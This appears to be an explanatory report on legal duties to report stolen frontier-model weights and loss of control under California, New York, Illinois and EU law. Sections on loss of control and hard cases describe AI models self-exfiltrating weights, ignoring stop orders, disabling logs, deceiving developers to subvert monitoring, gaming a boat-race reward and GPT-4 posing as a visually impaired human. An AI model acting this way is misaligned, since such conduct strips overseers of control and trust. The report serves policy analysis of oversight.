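# Mandatory Reporting of Stolen AI Model Weights and Loss of Control

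## What a reporting duty is and which laws impose one

An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority when a specified kind of failure happens. Airlines, car makers and drug companies have long had such duties. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and three US states have written similar ones for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The events they had in mind include the theft or copying of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model. The laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. A voluntary Code of Practice supplements the EU AI Act.

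### Model weights and loss of control

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called model weights. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them repeatedly, using enormous amounts of text and computing power, until the model can turn a question into a useful answer. California's legislators defined a weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training", and New York and Illinois copied the definition.

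Those numbers contain the full result of training. The software that runs the calculation is short by comparison, and usable versions of it are freely available. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips therefore has the whole model, for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on it. Ordinary users send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log what they do, block it or close their accounts. Someone with a copy avoids these controls, and can also retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Nobody can change the copied weights remotely, so the copy works for as long as its holder keeps it.

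Some developers publish their weights on purpose, so theft is a problem only for weights that a developer means to keep private. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) classes Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 as open-weight models and Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as closed ones. Exfiltration is the copying of private weights, without permission, out of the systems where they belong. An outside intruder or an employee may do it, or the model itself may, which is called self-exfiltration. According to the report, outsiders could not tell in 2025 whether the leading developers used basic protections such as access controls and insider-threat detection.

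Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for a model cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. A more likely case than a machine uprising is an AI agent (a model with tools for acting on computers) that keeps working after its operators order it to stop, or that switches off the logs they use to watch it. Self-exfiltration would combine stolen weights with loss of control, since a model running on somebody else's server is out of its developer's reach. This possibility is less remote than it was when legislators drafted these laws, because models under test broke into outside systems in 2026. All three state laws use the phrase "loss of control", but none defines it.

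### The five parts of a reporting duty

Every reporting duty has five parts: a trigger, a rule about who must report, a deadline, a recipient and some use for the report. Suppose an intruder copies a company's weights on 3 March and the company notices on 20 March. The trigger determines whether the copying is enough or whether someone must first be harmed. The rule about who must report determines whether the company is covered, given its size and the kind of model it has. The deadline depends heavily on whether the clock starts on 3 March, on 20 March or on the later day when the company's lawyers conclude that the event qualifies. The recipient may be an emergency agency, a financial regulator or a prosecutor, and these have very different staff and practices. The recipient may be able to use the report to warn other companies or order a repair, for example, or may only be able to file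 and count it.

Bommasani and colleagues divide the subject slightly differently, into reportable events, the information in a report, the reporting parties and the sharing of what they report. Their list does not include a deadline, which matters little for a long-term statistical system but a good deal when a theft is in progress.

The parts of a reporting duty depend on one another. A short deadline achieves little if the duty is triggered only after someone is injured, and a wide trigger is of little use when the recipient has nobody to read the reports.

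### Why California's experts wanted incident reports

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the policy report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. The report came out in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, and the legislature cited it in the act's opening findings.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting would give regulators information they lack. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might do harm, but a duty to report bad outcomes, such as harm to life or property, brings unforeseen causes to light. It also narrows the gap between what companies and governments know about the models. A company that learns of a widespread fault through reporting has a motive to repair it before it causes a larger failure, and pooled reports can expose a weakness that several companies share without realising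 it. Bommasani and colleagues expect standard reports to help officials and companies respond together, because both would work from the same information. They add that the duty is cheap compared with other kinds of regulation, because a company pays for a report only when something has gone wrong and officials need not monitor the company continuously.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that mandatory reporting has difficulties, including its cost. The US cybersecurity agency CISA expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years on its own mandatory incident reporting scheme. They think the benefits probably far exceed that sum. A scheme for frontier AI would probably also cost less, since CISA's covers organisations across the whole economy and there are only a few frontier AI developers. Under-reporting is the more serious worry. It seems to affect even mandatory systems, such as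 those for adverse reactions to vaccines, and a company whose model has been stolen has obvious reasons not to report it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest safe harbors or other incentives to report as one remedy.

They advised starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports came in, because systems elsewhere had collected so much that the useful reports were hard to find. They also recommended requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from users. SB 53 follows both recommendations fairly closely. Its reporting duty is triggered mostly by actual harm, and members of the public may also file reports.

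Some of the same people have since written about how to put the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, bases its case for SB 53 on an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench bad policy, and rules made too late leave people exposed. It argues that the state should therefore first require companies to produce evidence and then check it. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so this restates the earlier argument more than it independently tests it. Outside this group, John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

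### The four regimes on 4 December 2026

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the only one of the three state laws in force today. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI legislation, requires developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. The term covers four kinds of event, including some thefts of weights and some losses of control. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word. Newsom proposed wider incident reporting on 18 November 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but his recommendations do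 not change companies' current duties.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature was to pass later. This arrangement is common in the state and is known as a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article entirely, so descriptions of the act from 2025 are unreliable. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the duties begin on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The office may also write rules, including rules that require further information after an incident.

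Illinois was the last to adopt a reporting duty. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Section 15 has no starting date of its own, so it takes effect with the act as a whole, on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act starts on the same day. Some other duties in the Illinois act start later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 1 January 2028 for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, and the annual independent audits start no earlier. A developer in Illinois must report incidents to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and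 Office of Homeland Security, which is a single body, and the state's Attorney General.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to "providers" of general-purpose models classed as having "systemic risk". Providers are roughly the companies that develop these models and put them on the European market. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. This obligation has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice sets out what a provider should do to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still report incidents and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

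### Who has to report

The three state laws classify companies by the computing used to train their models and by their revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a training run, so the duty can apply before the model is finished. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted this test from California in the March amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

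Smaller frontier developers must report too, because the reporting clause in all three laws applies to "a frontier developer", without the word "large". Under the penalty clauses, however, only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report an incident. A small developer that hides a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law in California today, and will do so in New York and Illinois from January, but faces no fine under any of the three acts.

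The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can still count as small after its revenue passes the threshold. For example, a company that earned $300 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 counts as small through the end of 2026 and as large from January 1, 2027. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a conglomerate cannot avoid being classified as large by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

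It is less certain whether the laws cover companies that adapt other developers' models. California and New York count the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a firm that lightly fine-tunes another developer's very large open-weight model is probably not covered. Illinois's definition omits those words, which leaves more room to argue that the original developer's computing counts toward the modifying firm's total, though it seems unlikely that the legislature meant to cover every such firm.

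The laws exclude few companies by location. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring read all three laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and the state's Empire AI consortium. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

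None of the acts names a company. Illinois Senate Democrats, whose member sponsored SB 315, describe the large developers as companies that build models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which means OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify too. Outsiders have to guess which other companies are covered, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model. The small class would typically consist of well-funded laboratories that have begun a very large training run and sell little. New York and Illinois will make large developers somewhat easier to identify, because both states require them to file disclosure statements and must publish the names of those that do. SB 53 sets up no such register, but it requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions need updating, and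 to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover.

The EU's AI Act applies more widely than the American laws. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. A provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the act's transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. If a company with $50 million in revenue offered a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations in Europe and the United States, it would owe reports in the EU but in none of the three states. If the model were trained on 2 × 10^26 operations, the company would owe reports in all four places from January, but only the Commission could fine it for failing to report.

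The European class probably includes all the large American developers and some companies with smaller models, such as France's Mistral. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on incident reporting, and Meta refused to sign.

| Regime | Status on 4 December 2026 | Recipient of reports | Companies that must report |
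|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cal OES | All frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); fines only for large ones (over $500 million revenue) |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same thresholds as California, for models with a link to New York; some academic exemptions |
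| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, incident reporting included | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | Same thresholds as California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations), whatever their revenue |

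## When theft or copying of model weights must be reported

California requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to a death or an injury. New York and Illinois will apply the same rule from January. In the EU, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must report the theft even if it harms nobody. California's bill had no injury condition until legislators added one in late summer 2025. New York then dropped its own broader definition to match California's.

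### The elements of California's trigger

Theft of model weights is one of four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. In AGORA's copy of the act, someone must have accessed, modified or exfiltrated a frontier model's weights without authorization, in an event "that results in death or bodily injury".

The conduct element is broad because any one of the three acts satisfies it. An intruder who opens the files but copies nothing has still gained access, and one who alters the weights so that the model misbehaves when given a hidden cue has modified them. The statute does not define the three verbs or specify who must commit the acts, so an outsider, an employee or the model itself could satisfy this element.

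The frontier-model element excludes theft of a developer's smaller models, and of training code, research notes or passwords, however valuable they are to a rival. Its application to unfinished models is unclear. The reporting duty can apply before a model is finished, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A thief who copies the weights partway through the training run, at 6 × 10^25 operations, may not have copied a frontier model.

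The injury element excludes the most thefts. It leaves out every theft that has not yet physically hurt someone, even if a hostile government now holds the model. It also leaves out financial harm, so a theft would fall outside this category even if the thieves used the model to take $200 million from bank customers. SB 53 has a separate category for harm from a catastrophic risk, but property losses count there only above $1 billion. One injured person is enough to satisfy the injury element.

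That condition is hard to meet in practice because the developer cannot see what a stolen copy does. To know that it owed a report, a company would have to learn that someone had been injured, that an AI model had contributed to the injury, and that the model was the stolen one. The trigger does not require the company to investigate any of this.

The natural reading is that the injury clause applies to all three acts, because they share one object, the weights, and the clause comes after that object. The bill's history supports this reading. A lawyer might argue that the clause applies only to exfiltration, the last of the three, so that access alone would be reportable without any injury, but that argument is weak.

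Large developers must publish safety frameworks that describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", and the state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework. A theft in which nobody was hurt could therefore be evidence of a violation, but the developer would have no duty to report it. Without a report, the state would have to learn of the theft from another source, such as an employee or a journalist.

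### How the injury requirement entered SB 53

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it stood that month. At that stage, any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights was a critical safety incident, even if it caused no injury, and the developer had 15 days to report it to the Attorney General. This applied to all of a covered company's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

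The committee's July amendments left the weights trigger unchanged but made the reporting duty stricter in other places. They added a 24-hour notice for incidents that posed an imminent danger to life, and they required a report when a model first crossed one of its developer's danger thresholds.

The bill had changed by 5 September. In a second analysis under the same title, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The eighth limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the full Assembly's vote, repeats this item without comment.

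A comparison of the two versions shows that this item mostly describes the weights trigger. Of the four categories that survived, only theft of weights went from requiring no harm to requiring some. Loss of control already required harm in July. Another item on the list, the exclusion of models below the computing threshold, narrowed the weights trigger further. The later version dropped the July category for crossing a danger threshold.

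Neither analysis gives a reason for the change to weights in particular, so the reasons have to come from interest groups' letters. In a July letter that the committee printed at length, the California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups wrote that the bill should "eliminate vague triggers". They also objected that developers would have to report incidents in systems that other companies ran and the developers did not control.

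Both complaints about the July wording have some merit. Suppose a hospital software firm runs its own copy of an openly published model and a hacker tampers with it. That is arguably an unauthorized modification of the model's weights, so the original developer would have had to report an event it could not observe. "Access" is also vague. It might have covered an engineer with broader permissions than intended, or a former contractor's account that nobody had closed. Reports of that kind could have made the useful ones harder to find, as Bommasani and colleagues had warned.

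The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected on principle that companies might face investigation over "what a model might enable" when the model had not demonstrably done anything. The group was writing about the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, but applying the same principle to stolen weights would mean requiring a report only when the theft led to injury.

Vagueness is also an argument against the amendment. Whether somebody copied files out of a company's systems is a fairly definite question that investigators can often answer, but it is much less clear whether a particular injury "results" from a theft eight months earlier in another country. If the legislature wanted a clear trigger, it would have done better to drop "access" and keep exfiltration.

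The more serious objection is that a report is most useful before a stolen model has hurt anyone, when the police have the best chance of finding the thief and other developers can check whether they run the same vulnerable software. The July analysis quotes a passage from Bommasani and colleagues that lists near misses among the things reporting reveals in other industries. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is close to a textbook near miss. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, also considered the July version narrow, describing its incidents as "a tightly defined set".

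The legislature could also have taken a middle course, which it used elsewhere in the same definition. A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls triggers a report without any injury, provided the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Applying that test to stolen weights would have excluded a stray log-in but still required a report when a dangerous model was stolen. There is no public explanation of why the legislature chose the stricter condition for weights.

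The late change left parts of the act inconsistent. The 24-hour notice made sense in July, when a new theft could count as an incident because it threatened lives. In the enacted text, a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone, so this category cannot trigger the emergency notice any earlier. SB 53 also exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, but a company that voluntarily reports a theft that has hurt no one cannot be sure the exemption applies. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still gives the earlier bill's purpose, repeating word for word the committee's July description of a system meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes".

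The amendment seems to have settled the dispute over triggers. In September the trade groups still opposed the bill unless it changed further, and they wanted more flexibility than a fixed 15 days. But they no longer complained of vague triggers in their letter, as the committee printed it. Anthropic wrote in support of the bill and conceded only in general terms that no major legislation is perfect.

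### New York's original definition and its replacement

New York's legislature began with a test based on risk. An early State Senate print of the RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" as one of several kinds of event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One kind was "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version the legislature passed kept this list and added any known case of critical harm.

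The list of events was wider than California's. "Inadvertent release" would have covered an employee who published the weights by mistake, and "escape" suggests a model that gets out on its own. But a theft also had to be evidence of increased risk. One could argue that any theft of a highly capable model meets that test, because the developer has no control over the stolen copy. A narrower reading emphasizes that the incident must occur "in such a way" as to provide the evidence, so something more than the theft is necessary, such as test results showing that the model can help to make weapons, or signs that the thief means harm. In June 2025, ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, gave the example of a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model, which satisfies both readings.

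New York never applied this definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The compromise took much of California's wording and kept some of New York's provisions, but not the risk-based definition. The 8 January print of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts California's reporting trigger for model weights, which requires death or bodily injury.

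New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's 15 days, but for a theft the 72 hours now cannot start until someone has been hurt.

The change drew little attention. Morrison Foerster's summary of the amendment listed changes to the class of large developers, the fines and the starting date, but not the new definition of an incident. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's guide published by the National Law Review on 2 January 2026, was meant to describe the rules that would apply in 2027 and listed theft and escape of weights as reportable. The print that replaced those rules appeared six days later. Companies that based their compliance plans on such guides will have prepared to report more than the law now requires.

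The new office in the Department of Financial Services might use its rulemaking power to require reports of some thefts that the legislature's definition leaves out. It is unclear whether that power extends so far, and a developer would have a good argument that it does not.

Illinois copied California's definition too, so a theft without victims will be unreportable there as well.

### Exfiltrated weights under the EU rules

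The Code of Practice takes the opposite approach. Its safety and security chapter sets time limits for signatories to report serious incidents, which vary by type of consequence. Besides deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including exfiltration and self-exfiltration of model weights, so the duty to report does not depend on someone being injured.

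The schedule very likely covers theft by people as well as copying by the model itself. The wording leaves some doubt, because the schedule applies where the involvement of the signatory's model led to the event, which fits self-exfiltration better than theft by a person. But the Code names ordinary exfiltration alongside self-exfiltration, which would be pointless if only the model's own acts counted.

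It is harder to find the same rule in the AI Act. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

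The definition does not mention weights or cybersecurity breaches.

The best argument that theft qualifies is that it seriously harms property. A frontier model's weights cost a great deal to produce, and much of their commercial value depends on nobody else having them. The word "indirectly" also supports this argument, since it allows for intermediate steps between the incident and the harm. The act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) also mention model theft among the dangers providers should guard against.

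But the recital that mentions theft concerns the provider's separate duty to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. This suggests that the drafters considered theft and dealt with it there, rather than in the definition of a serious incident. The property argument is also weakened because a thief who copies the weights leaves the owner still holding them, and EU law protects trade secrets against misuse without treating them quite like other property. A break-in at a storage server is also not naturally described as an incident "of an AI system". When nobody has been harmed, the act's definition alone supports the Code only on a somewhat strained reading.

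This matters mainly for Meta and other providers that have not signed the Code, since signatories follow it anyway. Non-signatories could argue that they need not report a theft to the AI Office if it has no further consequences. The Commission could answer that the Code shows what the act requires. No public ruling has settled the question.

It is also unclear whether the act requires developers to report the theft of an unreleased model, which a thief may well prefer. The act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it had no duty to report. A signatory would be unwise to rely on that argument, because the Code calls for signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life.

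### One theft under each text

Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer's storage and copies all the weights of an unreleased model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer had $2 billion in revenue last year, sells older models in Europe and the United States, and has signed the Code. The developer discovers the copying within a week. The thief has not used the model, as far as anyone can tell, and nobody has been hurt.

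| Text | Condition beyond the copying itself | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | None | Yes |
| SB 53 as enacted | Death or bodily injury | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Probably, if tests had shown dangerous abilities |
| RAISE Act as amended | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Death or bodily injury | No |
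| EU Code of Practice | None, if the breach is serious | Yes |
| EU AI Act without the Code | One of the harms in Article 3(49) | Disputed |

Under these laws, a company in San Francisco has a clear duty to report the theft only to the EU AI Office in Brussels. Cal OES would learn of the theft only if the company or the AI Office chose to tell it. If the thief later used the model in an attack that injured a hospital patient, the company would have to report to Cal OES once it found out.

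### Hard cases

**Self-exfiltration.** A model that copies its own weights to an outside server meets the conduct element of the state laws, since none of them requires a human thief. The injury element must still be met. Other categories might make the event reportable sooner. For example, if the model deceived its developer to get out, the deception category requires only the increased risk, though it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

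A more speculative argument relies on the category for harm from a catastrophic risk. This category can cover the loss of more than $1 billion in property in an incident where a model evades its developer's control, and SB 53 counts intangible property. If a developer valued its secret weights at more than $1 billion, their escape could arguably be such a loss. The developer would probably answer that it still had the weights and had lost only their secrecy. The act also excludes falls in the value of a company's shares, which suggests that legislators did not want market value to count.

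An employee who works with the weights every day has authorized access, so that access doesn't have to be reported. But the authorization only covers use inside the company, and copying the weights to a private drive is unauthorized exfiltration on any sensible reading. If an employee with the right to publish models uploads the wrong file by mistake, it is unclear whether anyone has acted without authorization. New York's original phrase, "inadvertent release", would have resolved this.

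The state laws are unclear on whether theft of a partial copy must be reported. They define a model weight as a single numerical parameter, but the reporting trigger refers to "the model weights" of a frontier model, which could mean all of them. Developers usually store a large model in many files, and a thief who takes two-thirds of them probably can't run it. The question matters little in the three states because their triggers also require an injury, and a model that doesn't run is unlikely to hurt anyone. It matters more under the Code. A company might argue that an unusable fragment is not a serious breach, while the AI Office might reply that whoever got two-thirds of the files was close to getting the rest. A complete copy with the numbers rounded to save space should count as the model, since such copies often work nearly as well as the original.

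**Theft from a cloud host.** Many developers keep their models on cloud companies' computers. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and New York's law uses the same words. A host that notices a customer's weights leaving its data centre has no duty to report under either law, even if the host is also a frontier developer, because the model is not its own. The developer's duty depends on discovering the incident, so it may depend on how quickly the host tells the developer, and here their contract will matter more than either law.

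An attempted theft satisfies the conduct element if the intruder reaches the weights, even if they are cut off before copying them, but not if they get no further than an employee's email. In July 2025, the first case would have been reportable in California. Now neither is reportable in any of the three states unless someone suffers an injury. New York's original list, which also included the "critical failure" of technical controls, might have covered the first case. The Code's entry is for serious breaches, so it probably excludes an attempt that the company's defences stopped.

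A rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation doesn't require access to the original model's weights, so it triggers none of the current reporting rules for weights, even though the new model may have many of the original's abilities and none of its safeguards.

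The first RAISE Act came closer to covering distillation. Its safety incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which could describe mass querying through fake accounts if the querying increased the risk of critical harm. The early print also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, so theft of the distilled model's weights could count as a safety incident. The amended act contains neither provision.

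### Whether any theft is publicly known

As of late 2026, there is no publicly known theft of the weights of a model above the 10^26 threshold. In the best-known leak, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta had trained LLaMA with less than a hundredth of the computing that defines a frontier model today.

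The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Since January a developer in California could have had a frontier model stolen and lawfully told nobody, and the AI Office does not routinely publish the reports it receives. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. If a hacker stole the weights themselves today and nobody was physically harmed, SB 53 would still let the company decide whether to tell anyone.

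## When loss of control must be reported

A developer in California that loses control of a frontier model must report it if somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result. If nobody is hurt, the developer must report only harm that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, or deception by the model that made such harm materially more likely. New York and Illinois will apply the same wording from January. The EU's list of reportable results is broader, but it also omits a loss of control that leads to nothing worse.

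### Loss of control that injures someone

One category of critical safety incident in SB 53 is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". AGORA's copy of the act does not define the phrase, and neither do the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. California's legislature mentioned loss of control in its opening findings as a danger of advanced systems, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. New York's findings do not include the phrase.

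The closest thing to an official explanation is the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which a California court might consult if the wording is unclear. The committee classed loss of control as a kind of malfunction, in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". In one of its examples, a program learning to play a boat-racing game found that it scored more points by circling a harbour and ramming other boats than by finishing the race. Its programmers could have switched it off at any time. In another, GPT-4 tried during testing to hire a person to solve a puzzle that kept bots off a website, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight.

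These examples support a broad reading, on which a developer loses control whenever its model does harm with nobody directing it. On a narrower reading, which is closer to how safety researchers use the phrase, a developer loses control only when people are unable to direct or stop the model. Suppose an agent that sets insulin doses in a hospital gives one patient ten times the right amount while none of the nurses is watching. The developer must report the injury as a loss of control on the broad reading, but not on the narrow one, because the nurses could have overridden the agent.

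The narrow reading fits the wording better, because "loss" suggests that people tried to use their control and could not. The broad reading would also make most injuries caused by autonomous software critical safety incidents if a frontier model was involved. But the committee's description supports the broad reading, and a cautious company will probably report in both situations, since reporting takes little effort and the state can fine a large developer for failing to report.

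The category also doesn't specify whose control matters. A company that buys access to a model may be unable to stop its own agent while the developer could still cut off the agent's access. Elsewhere the act refers to the control of the "frontier developer or user", but here it names neither. The duty probably covers loss of control by either, because the wording doesn't limit it to the developer. If so, the developer will often depend on a customer to tell it about an incident.

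A loss of control that causes even one bodily injury, of any severity, must be reported. The harm must be physical, so a model that empties a pension fund or deletes a court's records falls outside this category, even if nobody could control it.

In July 2025, the bill covered loss of control causing "death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property", according to an analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and it set no minimum amount. The September version dropped the words about money and property, leaving only death and bodily injury. Public descriptions of the law tend to leave out this change. A press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, gives "loss of model control" as an example of what companies must report and does not mention injury.

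### Harm from a catastrophic risk

A developer whose model causes only financial damage has to look instead at the category for "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The act builds the definition of catastrophic risk from several elements:

- a foreseeable and material risk
- that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property
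- in a single incident
- in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user

The last phrase, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", describes one way catastrophic harm can happen. Evasion alone is not a reportable event under this phrase, because the harm must still pass one of the two thresholds. If a model evades its developer's control and does $400 million of damage, no catastrophic risk has materialized.

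The casualty threshold matters mainly for misuse, because when a developer has lost control of a model, a single injury is enough under the other category. Suppose terrorists make a nerve agent with help from a model that works exactly as its developer intended, and the agent kills 30 people. The attack is probably not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because the developer has not lost control of the model and fewer than 51 people died.

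Whether a loss of control must be reported usually depends on the $1 billion threshold. An agent that works on computers is far more likely to delete data, move money or interrupt a service than to injure somebody, and such damage must be reported only if it exceeds $1 billion. Few computing incidents have reached that amount. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did, with damage usually estimated at about $10 billion. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 also cost several billion dollars, but much of that came from cancelled flights and idle staff, which may not count as damage to or loss of property.

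The September 2025 changes lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, but they also narrowed which harm counts. The July bill had counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text counts only harm from a single incident. If an agent took $2,000 from each of a million bank accounts over six months, it would have stolen $2 billion in one scheme, but the thefts might count as a million separate incidents.

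A developer might also have to decide whether smaller harm counts when the risk behind it was large. Suppose a model able to do $5 billion of damage escapes its developer's control, and engineers stop it after $20 million. The better reading is that this harm does not count, because a risk of losing more than $1 billion materializes only when losses exceed that amount. One could argue instead that the category requires only a catastrophic risk and some harm resulting from it, and that both are present here.

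The committee seems to have had a looser reading in mind. Its September analysis gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an occasion for the emergency notice to the police. On the strict reading, discovering an unused weapon is not a critical safety incident, because the weapon has not harmed anyone, and emergency notice is required only for critical safety incidents. Either the committee misdescribed its own bill or it understood "harm" and "materialization" more loosely than a court probably would.

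A developer could also use the word "foreseeable" to avoid reporting, by arguing that a disaster nobody expected was not the materialization of a foreseeable risk, even though Bommasani and colleagues wanted incident reports partly because they reveal unforeseen causes. The argument is weak if "foreseeable" refers to the general kind of disaster, because the act itself names loss of control as a danger.

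Davis Wright Tremaine notes that all three states exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Agents always act through other software, such as a web browser or a command line, so developers may invoke this exclusion often. It should not apply when the model issued the commands that did the damage.

### Deception aimed at the developer

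The remaining category is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

No state defines "deceptive techniques". A false statement to an engineer surely qualifies, and so do forged log entries. Switching off a logging program without telling anyone is harder to classify. It conceals what follows, but an agent might do it only because the program was slowing down its task. The deception must also serve "to subvert" the controls, which suggests a purpose, and lawyers will disagree about what purpose means for a model. In practice a company would have to examine what the model did and any written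 reasoning it produced.

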